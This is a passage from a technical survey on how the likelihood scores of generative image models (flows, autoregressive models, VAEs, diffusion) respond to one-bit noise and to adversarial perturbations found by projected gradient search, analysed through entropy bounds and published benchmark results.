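The dimensionality of the images' surroundings covered almost the whole range from zero to 4,096 over noise variances from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. High-density images had low-dimensional surroundings even at quite small noise levels, while textured images had nearly full-dimensional ones even at quite large levels. This is evidence against the idea that all photographs lie on one surface of fixed dimension.

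One pixel step on this scale corresponds to a variance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is inside the range. Guth and colleagues caution that rounding pixels to whole numbers limits what can be learned from the data at variances close to this one. Their estimates are therefore less reliable for one-bit noise than for stronger noise.

The formulas also give the rise in bits that a correct model of noisy data would show for a single image. Each doubling of the noise variance adds about half a bit for every direction off the surface. An image with 400 effective dimensions out of 4,096 therefore gains 1,848 bits per doubling, while one with 4,000 gains only 48. A single pass mark would be too strict for smooth images such as skies or too lenient for textured ones such as gravel. A tester can instead group the images by smoothness and report the change for each group.

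### Narrow directions inside a trained flow

The Gaussian formula describes an ideal model, but a trained flow also has narrow directions that can be measured. Glow's generator, the inverse of the function f, turns a code z into an image. The singular values of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. A singular value of 0.01 means a unit step in the code along the corresponding direction moves the image by 0.01, so a step of 0.01 in the image moves the code by one unit. In a linear flow, the squared singular values are the variances λᵢ.

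Asim and colleagues plotted the singular values of a Glow model at three random face photographs from the CelebA collection and found that the values fell off strongly. In a separate measurement averaged over 100 test images, they found that random changes to an image moved its code further than natural changes of comparable size. They made the natural changes by moving from the code of one test image towards that of another.

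The measurements cover only three images, and they show what the model learned, not whether the photographs really vary so little in those directions. They do fit the Gaussian picture. Lu and colleagues point out that in high dimensions most codes from a standard Gaussian lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55. The noise pushes the codes out to about 96, where the simple density is far lower. In a real flow the stretching term can change too, so the singular values alone do not predict the whole change in score.

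### When density grows without limit

If the narrow directions shrink to zero width, the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. According to the manifold hypothesis, photographs and other natural data lie close to such a surface. A density can grow without limit on the surface, as it can in spikes at whole-number pixel values.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two possible data values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow bell curve on each. Making both curves ten times narrower raises the density at the two points tenfold, which adds 3.32 bits to the average log-likelihood. Changing the weights from the correct values to 0.8 and 0.2 subtracts 0.84 bits. A model with the wrong weights and narrower curves therefore gets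 a higher likelihood than one with the correct weights and wider curves, and further narrowing can raise it without limit.

The narrower curves also make the score more sensitive. Moving an input 0.05 away from its data point lowers the score by 18 bits when the standard deviation is 0.01, and by about 1,800 bits when it is 0.001.

No training method can remove this instability. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that if a sequence of full-dimensional density models comes to reproduce data on an infinitely thin set, the density must grow without limit at or arbitrarily near every point of the set. Almost everywhere else, it must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to zero. The paper recommends judging such models by their samples instead of their test likelihoods. The split into entropy and mismatch also fails for such data, because the entropy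 is minus infinity and the KL divergence is plus infinity.

Real photographs don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Asim and colleagues note that sensor noise gives any class of images some width in every direction. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reply, in effect, that data close to a thin surface still have a sharply peaked density, and they found the same training problem in experiments on such data. Adding noise during training widens the peaks, and *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes this as necessary to keep its flows' likelihood on face images bounded.

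Models of whole-number data and properly dequantized density models do not have this unlimited growth, but their scores can still fall steeply, as in the example of images whose pixel values are all multiples of 8.

### Recorded bits or human similarity

Whether the mismatch counts as a fault depends on what the model ought to represent. Li and Kluger argue that the model should agree with human judgement. People can hardly distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their noisy copies, even at π = 1. Li and Kluger assume that a human-like model of images would be close to the true distribution of the data. Trained models separate clean and noisy images sharply, so Li and Kluger conclude that these models put too much weight on the last bit of each pixel, which has little to do with an image's content.

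The argument's weak point is its assumption that human judgement and the data distribution agree at this scale. People might not notice that an image's pixel values are all multiples of 8, but a program can easily check. Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model of such images for treating each level and its two neighbours as equally likely, because doing so raises its NLL on clean images by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per dimension.

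Li and Kluger also argue that noise is natural, so a model that handles it poorly fits natural data poorly. But recorded images already contain camera noise, which a good model has learned, and the test adds more noise on top of it. Their argument is stronger when the model will have to score images from noisier cameras than the ones that took its training images.

Work on perceptual distance suggests that the two targets are partly compatible. Ohayon and colleagues measure the distance between two images by blurring the density by many different amounts and comparing the gradients of the log-density around each image. They reject the difference in log-density as a measure of distance because, for example, a Gaussian centred on zero gives x and −x the same density however far apart they are. For Gaussian data, the square of their distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided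 by the corresponding variance, so random noise raises NLL on average by half the mean squared distance.

This measure is especially sensitive to changes in smooth images, such as a clear blue sky, and to changes that lead away from a low-dimensional surface. Ohayon and colleagues computed it with a denoiser trained on ImageNet, without human ratings. It predicted people's judgements of image similarity at least as well as leading measures trained on such ratings. Some of the steepness of a correct density in smooth regions therefore seems to have a counterpart in human vision. However, the result concerns which changes people notice more than others, and does not establish how many bits a correct model's score should fall after an invisible change.

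The target distribution should depend on how the model will be used. A lossless compression program has to reproduce every bit, so its model should fit the recorded data, and a mismatch with artificially noisy images is not a defect. An anomaly detector that has to accept pictures from many cameras should not flag an image because of one extra step of sensor noise, so the same mismatch is a failure in that case. The tester should specify the intended data distribution before running the test, and include the noise only if the model will have to handle it.

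## Running the one-bit noise test on image models

Li and Kluger published the one-bit noise test in 2022 as a quick check on likelihood models. Running it requires only a model's scores, not access to its gradients or internal states.

### The procedure

1. Load the test images as 8-bit whole numbers, after any resizing.
2. For each colour value, draw −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities π/2, 1 − π and π/2, and add the result to the value.
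3. Score the images with one trained model at π = 0 (the clean images), π = 0.5 and π = 1.
4. Average each set of scores over the images and subtract the clean average:

$$\Delta_\pi = L_\pi - L_0$$

Here L is the average NLL in bits per dimension. In a CIFAR-10 image, the noise changes about 1,536 of the 3,072 values at π = 0.5 and all of them at π = 1. Li and Kluger report the absolute difference, but keeping the sign is better because a bound can also improve under noise if its gap closes. The procedure also works for other whole-number data. Li and Kluger mention 16-bit audio, where one step is one part in 65,536.

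### Choices left to the tester

The noise can turn a 0 into −1 or a 255 into 256, and Li and Kluger state no rule for these cases. A model with 256 possible values per colour cannot score −1 or 256. Clipping changes them back to 0 and 255, so at π = 1 about half of the 0s and 255s stay unchanged. Reflection changes them to 1 and 254, so at π = 1 every 0 becomes 1 and every 255 becomes 254. The entropy bound holds under both rules, but the scores can differ because the pixel networks of van den Oord and colleagues often gave 0 and 255 much more probability than other values. A tester should state the rule used and the share of test values at 0 and 255. If that share is large, running the test under both rules is worthwhile.

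Wrapping is a third possibility and is usually accidental. Many programs store pixels as unsigned 8-bit integers, in which 255 + 1 gives 0, so a white pixel turns black. Converting the image to a wider integer type before adding the noise prevents this.

The noise should be independent for each colour value. If a program draws one step per pixel and applies it to red, green and blue, the entropy of the noise falls to a third, from 1.5 to 0.5 bits per dimension at π = 0.5 and from 1 to 0.33 at π = 1. Using the usual higher values would then make the test too lenient.

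Some models, including many diffusion models, take a noise level as an extra input. Li and Kluger set this level to zero when scoring all such models, even on noisy images. Raising it would condition the model on noise, so the score would come from a different density.

Li and Kluger also don't report how many noise draws they used or give intervals for their averages. These omissions matter little for a change of a whole bit, but a good deal for some of the smaller differences below.

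### Results for standard models

The table gives Li and Kluger's scores in bits per dimension for eight models from 2017 to 2021, all trained in the ordinary way. VDM stands for variational diffusion model, VDVAE for very deep variational autoencoder, and IN-64 for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. A dash means Li and Kluger report no score.

| Model | Family | Score | CIFAR-10, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | IN-64, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
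|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ (2017) | Autoregressive | Exact | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 | 3.52 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| PixelSNAIL (2018) | Autoregressive | Exact | 2.85 | 3.83 | 3.99 | – | – | – |
| Sparse Transformer (2019) | Autoregressive | Exact | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.89 |
| Flow++ (2019) | Flow | Bound | 3.09 | 3.86 | 4.08 | 3.69 | 3.82 | 3.99 |
| DenseFlow (2021) | Flow | Bound | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
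| VDVAE (2020) | Autoencoder | Bound | 2.84 | 3.90 | 4.10 | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| ScoreFlow (2021) | Diffusion | Bound | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.99 | – | – | – |
| VDM (2021) | Diffusion | Bound | 2.49 | 3.75 | 3.97 | 3.40 | 3.76 | 3.88 |

Li and Kluger list the two flows with the exact models, but dequantization makes their scores bounds.

On CIFAR-10, the scores rise by 0.77 to 1.26 bits per dimension at π = 0.5 and by 0.99 to 1.48 at π = 1. The Sparse Transformer's rise of 1.02 at π = 0.5 is about 3,130 bits per image. On ImageNet-64, the rises per dimension are much smaller, between 0.13 and 0.36 at π = 0.5. Because each of these images has 12,288 values, however, the Sparse Transformer's rise of 0.29 is about 3,560 bits per image, more than on CIFAR-10.

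Li and Kluger set no threshold for passing the test. They conclude that all the models fail "more or less equally". This fairly describes the noisy CIFAR-10 scores, which span only 0.15 bits at π = 0.5, compared with 0.60 for the clean scores. It does not describe how much the scores rise with noise, since the rise for VDM, which has the best clean score, is over 60% larger than for Flow++, which has the worst. Ranking models by their rise alone would put VDM last on CIFAR-10, even though it has the lowest NLL at all three noise settings.

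Increasing π from 0.5 to 1 doubles the variance of the noise. For a Gaussian model, the rise would also double, and VDVAE's rise on ImageNet-64 roughly does, going from 0.14 to 0.30. The Sparse Transformer's rise on CIFAR-10 goes only from 1.02 to 1.18. This may be because an autoregressive model detects the noise in the pixels it has already scored and widens its later predictions. Li and Kluger don't test this, but a tester could by plotting the rise against pixel position.

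The origin of some clean scores is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues list 2.49 as VDM's score with data augmentation, training that included altered copies of the images. Without augmentation, VDM scored 2.65. Li and Kluger do not say which version they tested with noise. If it was the one without augmentation, VDM's rise at π = 0.5 would be 1.10 instead of 1.26.

A later paper by the same researchers and a colleague adds to the uncertainty. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists clean CIFAR-10 scores of 3.06 for Flow++ and 2.87 for VDVAE, while the 2022 paper lists 3.09 and 2.84. Differences of 0.03 hardly affect a rise of about one bit, but they are as large as some of the gaps between models on noisy images.

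### A verdict from the entropy bound

The noise has an entropy of 1.5 bits per value at π = 0.5 and 1 bit at π = 1, and an exact score that rises by more than this must include some mismatch. When the rise is measured from each model's own clean score, no model exceeds the limit at π = 0.5. At π = 1, the mismatch is at least 0.18 bits for the Sparse Transformer, 0.14 for PixelSNAIL and 0.09 for PixelCNN++. This ranking is misleading because a model with a poor clean score has a higher limit.

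Holding every model to the same bound, based on the best clean score of any model, removes that advantage. Zheng and colleagues reached 2.42 in 2023 with data augmentation, which gives these entropy bounds:

- 2.42 + 1.5 = 3.92 at π = 0.5
- 2.42 + 1 = 3.42 at π = 1

At π = 0.5, every model in the table scores below 3.92 bits per dimension, so the entropy bound does not establish a mismatch for any of them. At π = 1, the three exact scores exceed the bound of 3.42 by 0.56 to 0.59 bits per dimension. The Sparse Transformer's mismatch with the noisy images is therefore at least 0.56 bits per dimension, or about 1,720 bits per image. Of that 0.56, 0.18 comes from the rise under noise and 0.38 from the gap between the model's clean score of 2.80 and the 2.42 used in the bound.

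The 2.42 is an estimate, and it may be slightly too low because Zheng and colleagues chose the augmented model by its test performance. It would have to be too low by more than half a bit to change the verdict at π = 1. A more recent result suggests that it is too high instead. In 2025, Li and colleagues reached 2.35 with a diffusion model that generates an image from coarse detail to fine. This lowers the entropy bounds to 3.85 at π = 0.5 and 3.35 at π = 1, and raises the proven mismatch of the exact models at π = 1 to between 0.63 and 0.66 bits. PixelCNN++, at 3.84, still just passes at π = 0.5.

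Li and colleagues also compressed CIFAR-10 with their model, at an average of 2.37 bits per dimension. The entropy sets a lower limit on both the average lossless compression rate and the NLL, so this result is a useful check on the 2.35. The compression method needs many extra bits to start, which makes it inefficient for single images.

At π = 1, the scores of models evaluated with bounds exceed 3.42 by 0.55 to 0.68 bits. This excess may come from loose bounds instead of a mismatch between the models and the noisy data. VDM, for example, could in principle match the noisy data perfectly if its bound were 0.55 bits too high on noisy images. Li and Kluger's results don't rule this out. Rescoring the images with more importance samples would be a first check.

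Comparing models directly can reveal mismatch that the entropy bound misses. If one model scores worse than another on noisy images, its mismatch is at least the difference between their scores. On CIFAR-10 at π = 0.5, VDM scores 3.75, so the mismatch is at least 0.07 bits for the Sparse Transformer and 0.09 bits for PixelCNN++. Li and Kluger's best noise-trained model scores 3.62, which raises these lower bounds to 0.20 and 0.22 bits.

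The choice of π also affects how easily the entropy bound can prove a violation. The noise has its highest entropy, 1.58 bits, at π = 2/3, where −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely. At π = 1 the entropy is 1 bit, so a violation is easier to prove.

On ImageNet-64, the entropy bound is inconclusive at both settings. The lowest clean score in the table, DenseFlow's 3.35, gives bounds of 4.85 and 4.35, and no noisy score exceeds 4.00. Li and colleagues' 2025 model scored 2.95 on ImageNet-64. If that score applied to the same images, the bound at π = 1 would be 3.95, and PixelCNN++ would exceed it by 0.05 bits. But ImageNet-64, like ImageNet-32, exists in two versions, and neither the 2022 nor the 2025 paper specifies which one it used. A difference between the versions could easily account for the 0.05 bits.

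Comparing models within the 2022 table avoids this problem if Li and Kluger scored every model on the same files. VDVAE's noisy scores of 3.66 and 3.82 imply a mismatch of at least 0.18 bits for PixelCNN++ and 0.07 bits for the Sparse Transformer at both noise settings. VDVAE's scores are upper bounds on its NLL, so its true NLL may be lower, but these minimum mismatches would still hold.

### Does recent progress lie in the last bit?

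On CIFAR-10, the Sparse Transformer leads PixelCNN++ by 0.12 bits per dimension on clean images, but by only 0.02 at π = 0.5. In total, the lead drops from about 370 to about 60 bits per image. Li and Kluger infer that much of the progress among likelihood models from 2017 to 2019 consists of better predictions of the least significant bit, the last binary digit of each pixel value, which matters little to an image's content.

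The next table extends the comparison to the other models. Each entry is a model's lead over PixelCNN++ in bits per dimension, so a negative number means PixelCNN++ scored better.

| Model | CIFAR-10, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | IN-64, π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSNAIL | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Sparse Transformer | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
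| Flow++ | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DenseFlow | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| VDVAE | 0.08 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ScoreFlow | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| VDM | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The CIFAR-10 columns mostly fit the claim. VDM's lead of 0.43 shrinks to 0.04 at π = 1, and VDVAE falls behind. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, though. Because of rounding alone, the Sparse Transformer's lead of 0.02 could be from 0.01 to 0.03, so the sixfold reduction that Li and Kluger report could be less than fourfold or more than tenfold.

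On ImageNet-64, by contrast, the Sparse Transformer's lead over PixelCNN++ grows from 0.08 to 0.11 bits with noise, DenseFlow keeps nearly all of its lead, and VDVAE goes from a tie to a lead of 0.18. Li and Kluger's own network, which adds attention layers to PixelCNN++, leads it by only 0.03 on clean images after ordinary training, but by 0.16 at π = 0.5. All these comparisons depend on one PixelCNN++ model. The published scores that Li and colleagues collected in 2025 include none for PixelCNN++ on ImageNet-64, so its score of 3.52 may come from a version trained specially for the 2022 paper. Even so, the scores don't support extending the claim from CIFAR-10 to images in general.

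The inference itself also has a problem, because the noise changes more than the last bits. Adding or subtracting one always flips a value's last bit, so at π = 0.5 the last bit of every noisy value is a fair coin flip, apart from effects at 0 and 255, and no model can predict it. Any lead that came from predicting last bits would therefore have to disappear, as the claim requires. But half of all one-step changes also alter higher bits. Lowering 120 to 119, for example, changes the last four binary digits.

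A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that the next pixel value is 120. Model A gives 120 a probability of 0.5 and gives 119 and 121 a probability of 0.2 each. Model B gives 120 a probability of 0.4 and each neighbour 0.25. With the earlier pixels left unchanged, the average NLL of this one value in bits is:

| | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.66 | 2.32 |
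| Model B | 1.32 | 1.66 | 2.00 |

A's lead of 0.32 bits disappears at π = 0.5 and reverses at π = 1. Part of that lead comes from the first seven binary digits, which 120 and 121 share. A gives the pair a probability of 0.70 and B gives it 0.65, which accounts for 0.11 bits. The remaining 0.21 bits come from A's better prediction of the last digit.

A model can predict the last bit more precisely because it captures the image's content better. For example, a model that recognizes a patch of clear sky can predict the next pixel to within one or two intensity levels. One-bit noise hides this precision just as it would hide precision gained from artifacts of the file format.

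The split in the example suggests a more direct test for exact autoregressive models. Each prediction divides into two factors:

$$p(x_i \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{pair} \mid \text{past}) \times p(x_i \mid \text{pair}, \text{past})$$

where the pair consists of the two values that share their first seven binary digits. Adding up the logarithms over the test set divides a model's clean NLL into a last-bit part and a part for the higher bits. It takes no more passes through the network than ordinary scoring. Running it on the Sparse Transformer and PixelCNN++ would show how much of the 0.12 bits comes from last bits. The earlier pixels would still be at full precision, so the higher-bit part would not be the exact NLL of a 7-bit image, but the comparison would need no noise at all. Li and Kluger do not report such a split.

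### Later versions and reruns

Li and Kluger submitted their paper in October 2022 and have posted no revision. A workshop version from the same year, *Noise-Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation with Score-Based Sampling* (Li and Kluger, 2022), reports slightly worse quality for the generated images, but this difference does not affect the noise test.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Li and colleagues evaluate their 2025 models on clean likelihood, compression and anomaly detection, and Shen and colleagues also compare clean scores. In the closest later experiment, Lu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to house-number images in 2026. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 pixel steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is much larger than one-bit noise.

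The existing results give some reason to doubt that the newest CIFAR-10 gains would persist under the test. Li and colleagues' score of 2.35 is 0.45 bits better than the Sparse Transformer's clean score. They adapted their network and training procedure from VDM. VDM's lead over the Sparse Transformer falls from 0.31 bits on clean images to 0.07 at π = 0.5 and 0.01 at π = 1.

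## Searching for the worst small perturbation

Random noise spreads its effect over every direction of the input, so a random-noise test can miss a single direction in which the score is extremely steep. Take a Gaussian model of 3,072 values with a standard deviation of 10 in 3,071 directions and 0.1 in the remaining one. Noise of variance 1 raises the NLL by an average of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3071}{100}+\frac{1}{0.01}\right) \approx 65 \text{ nats}$$

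or 0.03 bits per dimension. The typical length of this noise is √3,072, about 55. A perturbation of the same length along the thin direction, starting from the mean, costs

$$\frac{3072}{2 \times 0.01} = 153{,}600 \text{ nats}$$

or 72 bits per dimension. Repeating the random test hardly helps. Gaussian noise moves the input even a tenth of that distance along the thin direction only about once in 33 million draws.

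### The worst direction in a Gaussian model

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, derived the most damaging perturbation for any input to a Gaussian model, given a limit ε on its Euclidean length. If the data are centred on zero and xᵢ is the input's coordinate along an axis with variance λᵢ, the perturbation along that axis is

$$\delta_i = \frac{x_i}{2\eta\lambda_i - 1}$$

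The value of η makes the perturbation's length equal ε and keeps every denominator positive. Each coordinate moves away from the mean, and the multiplier is largest where the variance is smallest. In the example above, a typical input has a coordinate of about 0.1 in the thin direction and 10 in each of the others. With ε = 55, the coordinate in the thin direction moves by about 55 and each of the others by about 0.001.

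At the mean, the worst perturbation lies entirely along the direction in which the data vary least. Pope and colleagues show that this direction is also best for an attacker who has to add one fixed perturbation to every input. The terms that depend on the individual input average to zero, so the log-likelihood in the example again falls by 153,600 nats on average, even if the attacker never sees the input.

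The drop in log-likelihood also depends on how the tester measures the size of the perturbation. Image experiments usually limit the change to each colour value rather than the total length of the perturbation. Suppose the limit is one grey level. If the thin direction is a pattern spread evenly over all 3,072 values, changing each value by one level moves the image 55 units along it and lowers the log-likelihood by the full 153,600 nats. If the thin direction is a single colour value, the image can move only one unit along it. Starting from the mean, the worst perturbation then lowers the log-likelihood by 65 nats, no more than random steps of one level do.

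As with random noise, a steep fall does not prove a poor fit, because the Gaussian model in this example fits the data exactly. But a search that makes no random choices adds no entropy, because it always turns the same whole-number image into the same perturbed image. By the entropy bound, the mismatch between the model and the perturbed images is therefore at least as large as the rise in NLL.

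### Projected gradient search

Neural networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, so a tester has to search for it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)})\right)\right]$$

L is the NLL, and its gradient shows which way to change each value to raise the NLL. The search moves every value by α in that direction. The projection then returns any value beyond the limit to the nearest allowed one. Suppose two pixels start at 100, the limit is 2, α is 1, and the gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second. The first step moves the pixels to 101 and 99, and the second moves them to 102 and 98. A third step would move them to 103 and 97, so the projection returns them to 102 and 98.

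Subtracting the step instead of adding it lowers the NLL, which is what an attacker needs to get an abnormal image past an anomaly detector.

The search can exploit weaknesses of the evaluator as well as of the model, and these precautions help to separate the two:

1. Start from a small random offset. At a peak of the density the gradient is zero, and a search that starts exactly there never moves.
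2. If the score uses random dequantization noise or probe vectors, draw new ones at each step. Score the final image and its clean original with a shared set that the search has not used.
3. Keep the values between 0 and 255 and round them to whole numbers before the final scoring. Otherwise the search may only have moved the image off the density's spikes. Pope and colleagues do not mention rounding.
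4. If the score is a bound, rescore the result with more importance samples.
5. Double the number of steps until the result stops changing, and try several starting offsets.
6. Score a control in which each value moves up or down by the full limit at random.

Even a careful search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case change, because a better search might find something worse.

Some autoregressive models treat the 256 levels as separate categories, so the NLL has no gradient with respect to the value being predicted. A tester can instead change one value at a time and keep each change that raises the NLL, but every trial requires another pass through the network.

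### Attacks on Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues ran the search on Glow and on RealNVP, an earlier flow. The table gives the average NLL, in bits per dimension, for Glow after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 column covers 10,000 test images and 32 search steps, and the other covers 1,200 bedroom photographs from LSUN Bedroom and 40 steps.

| Limit per colour value, in grey levels | CIFAR-10 | LSUN Bedroom |
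|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |
| 16 | – | 35.8 |
| 32 | – | 36.4 |

At a limit of one grey level, the CIFAR-10 score rises by 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 8,900 bits per image. In Li and Kluger's test, random steps of one level raised the scores of two other flows by about 1 bit per dimension. At this size, the search seems to raise the score about three times as much as random noise, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. At a limit of two levels, Glow averages 14 bits per dimension, which is worse than the 8 bits of a model that assigns equal probability to every pixel value.

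The average NLL of two million at a limit of eight levels is unreliable. Pope and colleagues found that Glow's CIFAR-10 scores varied between evaluations at limits of eight or more, while the variation below eight was negligible. They identified two sources of randomness, the dequantization noise and the random starting values of some of Glow's matrices. Computing determinants differently made the results more stable. The highest NLL they saw was 10¹⁶, and one such image among 10,000 would alone raise the average to 10¹². A median would be more informative. The NLL of their example image, a picture of a frog, rose from 1.6 to 150 at the same limit of eight levels, which is still far below the average.

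The score levels off at about 36 on the bedroom photographs. This could be a property of the model, or 40 steps could be too few to use the larger limits. The RealNVP results, all at a limit of eight levels, show how much the number of steps can matter.

| Perturbation | CelebA | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Uniform random noise | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Search, 10 steps | 14.3 | 10.9 |
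| Search, 20 steps | 17.9 | 14.4 |
| Search, 50 steps | 24.9 | 19.8 |

The scores were still rising at 50 steps, so the true worst case is probably higher. The random control is somewhat too weak, because uniform noise between −8 and 8 has on average only a third of the squared length of a perturbation that moves every value by the full eight levels. In a Gaussian model, tripling the squared length would triple the average rise, from 2.9 to 8.7 bits on CelebA, which is still less than the 22.0 bits the search achieved.

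For the opposite attack, Pope and colleagues started from images in which every colour value was random and used 100 steps to lower their NLL under the CIFAR-10 Glow model. Such images have an entropy of 8 bits per dimension, so no model can average less than that on them. With changes of at most eight grey levels, the search lowered the NLL of one image to 4.2 bits per dimension, not far above Glow's average of 3.4 on real test images.

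Counting images gives a lower limit on the NLL that any search of this kind can reach from a random image. At most 2^(tD) whole-number images can have an NLL of t bits per dimension or less, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Each has at most 17^D neighbours within eight levels. If t is below 8 − log₂ 17 = 3.91, these neighbourhoods cover a negligible share of the 256^D possible images, so a random image almost certainly lies outside them. The 4.2 is therefore close to the lowest score that such an attack could reach under any model, although the comparison is only approximate if the attacked image had fractional values.

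### Variational autoencoders

Published attacks on variational autoencoders mostly aim at the reconstruction, the image that the decoder produces from the input's code. Early versions chose a target image and looked for a small change to the input that made the reconstruction resemble the target. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the maximum-damage attack, which needs no target and moves the reconstruction as far as possible:

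$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left\| g(z_\delta) - g(\mu(x)) \right\|$$

Here g is the decoder, μ(x) is the centre of the encoder's distribution of codes for the clean input, and z_δ is a code drawn for the perturbed input.

Almost any change to the input alters the reconstruction slightly, as does the random draw of the code, so Camuto and colleagues allow the reconstruction to move by up to a distance r. A model is r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction stays within r of the clean one more often than not. The robustness margin R is the perturbation length below which the model is r-robust to every perturbation. To estimate R, they start by limiting the perturbation's length to 10, run the attack with five restarts and count how many reconstructions stay within r. They then lower the limit until at least half do. A weak attack makes the estimated margin too large.

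They also derive an approximate lower bound on the margin from two properties of the encoder:

$$R \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

σ_min is the smallest standard deviation in the encoder's distribution of codes. p is the probability that the reconstruction of the unperturbed input stays within r, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. The Jacobian norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of μ, so it limits how far a small perturbation can shift the code.

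If σ_min is 0.1, p is 0.84 and the Jacobian norm is 0.5, the margin is at least about 0.2. A perturbation of that length shifts the centre of the codes by at most 0.1, or one standard deviation, and about half the codes still give an acceptable reconstruction even in the worst case. More encoder noise raises the bound as long as p stays high. Too much noise spoils the reconstructions of clean inputs, which lowers p, and the bound reaches zero when p is 0.5.

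The formula treats the encoder as linear near the input and ignores changes in the spread of the codes. Camuto and colleagues checked the second simplification by attacking 25 inputs per model on three image collections, and found that shifts in the centre of the codes caused most of the damage. To test the role of encoder noise, they trained models on MNIST's small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to the encoder's standard deviation. With r = 4, the estimated margin grew with the added amount.

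The evidence on the Jacobian norm is weaker. Camuto and colleagues did not vary the norm separately, because penalizing it during training made the models generate worse images. In other models, they gave more weight to the KL term of the evidence lower bound. This reduced the norm but also increased the encoder noise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the norm from that of the noise.

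In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) fixed the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder and found that the encoder noise then mattered little on MNIST. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Smaller constants gave much larger margins.

*Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto and Willetts, 2022) suggests how the two results can both hold. Noise in the codes during training penalizes a decoder whose output changes quickly from one code to the next, so more noise encourages a smaller Lipschitz constant. Barrett and colleagues held the constants fixed, which removed this indirect effect. The explanation is plausible but not proven. The inequality that Camuto and Willetts use gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, but a guarantee would need an upper limit. They also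 acknowledge that the error bands overlap in one of their robustness experiments.

These margins depend heavily on r. Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 for MNIST images of 784 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the reconstruction can then change by a root mean square of 0.29 per pixel, over a quarter of the full range, and still count as robust.

A large margin also does not guarantee a stable likelihood score. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs an image perfectly and produces the same reconstruction after a perturbation of length 3. If its decoder assumes Gaussian pixel errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reconstruction term of the evidence lower bound still falls by 3²/(2 × 0.1²) = 450 nats. The likelihood that Camuto and colleagues report under attack is that of the original image given the perturbed image's code. Testing the score itself requires running the projected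 gradient search on the evidence lower bound of the perturbed image.

### Diffusion and flow-matching models

Some recent attacks on diffusion models use the same kind of search to stop people from fine-tuning a model to imitate the person in a set of photographs. *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (2025) describes small changes to the photographs that maximize the model's training loss during fine-tuning. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes projected gradient descent with a limit on the change to each pixel as the common method.

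*DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot controllers that use flow matching, in which a network turns noise into a series of actions by following a learned velocity over several steps. Attacks on any of the first few steps succeeded almost every time. Attacking a single step worked best on average, and targeting more steps weakened the attack.

None of these three attacks targets a likelihood. The fine-tuning attacks come closest because they maximize a denoising error, and a diffusion model's evidence lower bound combines denoising errors at many noise levels. A perturbation that raises this error may therefore also lower the bound, by an amount that depends on how the bound weights each noise level.

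Attacking the probability-flow score directly takes a lot of compute. If one score takes 200 passes through the network, a 32-step search takes 6,400 passes per image, plus the compute for the gradients. It takes less compute to search on the evidence lower bound, using a few random noise levels per step, and then score only the final image with the probability-flow ODE. This may miss the worst perturbation, but any large change in the final score is still evidence of sensitivity.

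### Why a likelihood threshold cannot guarantee detection

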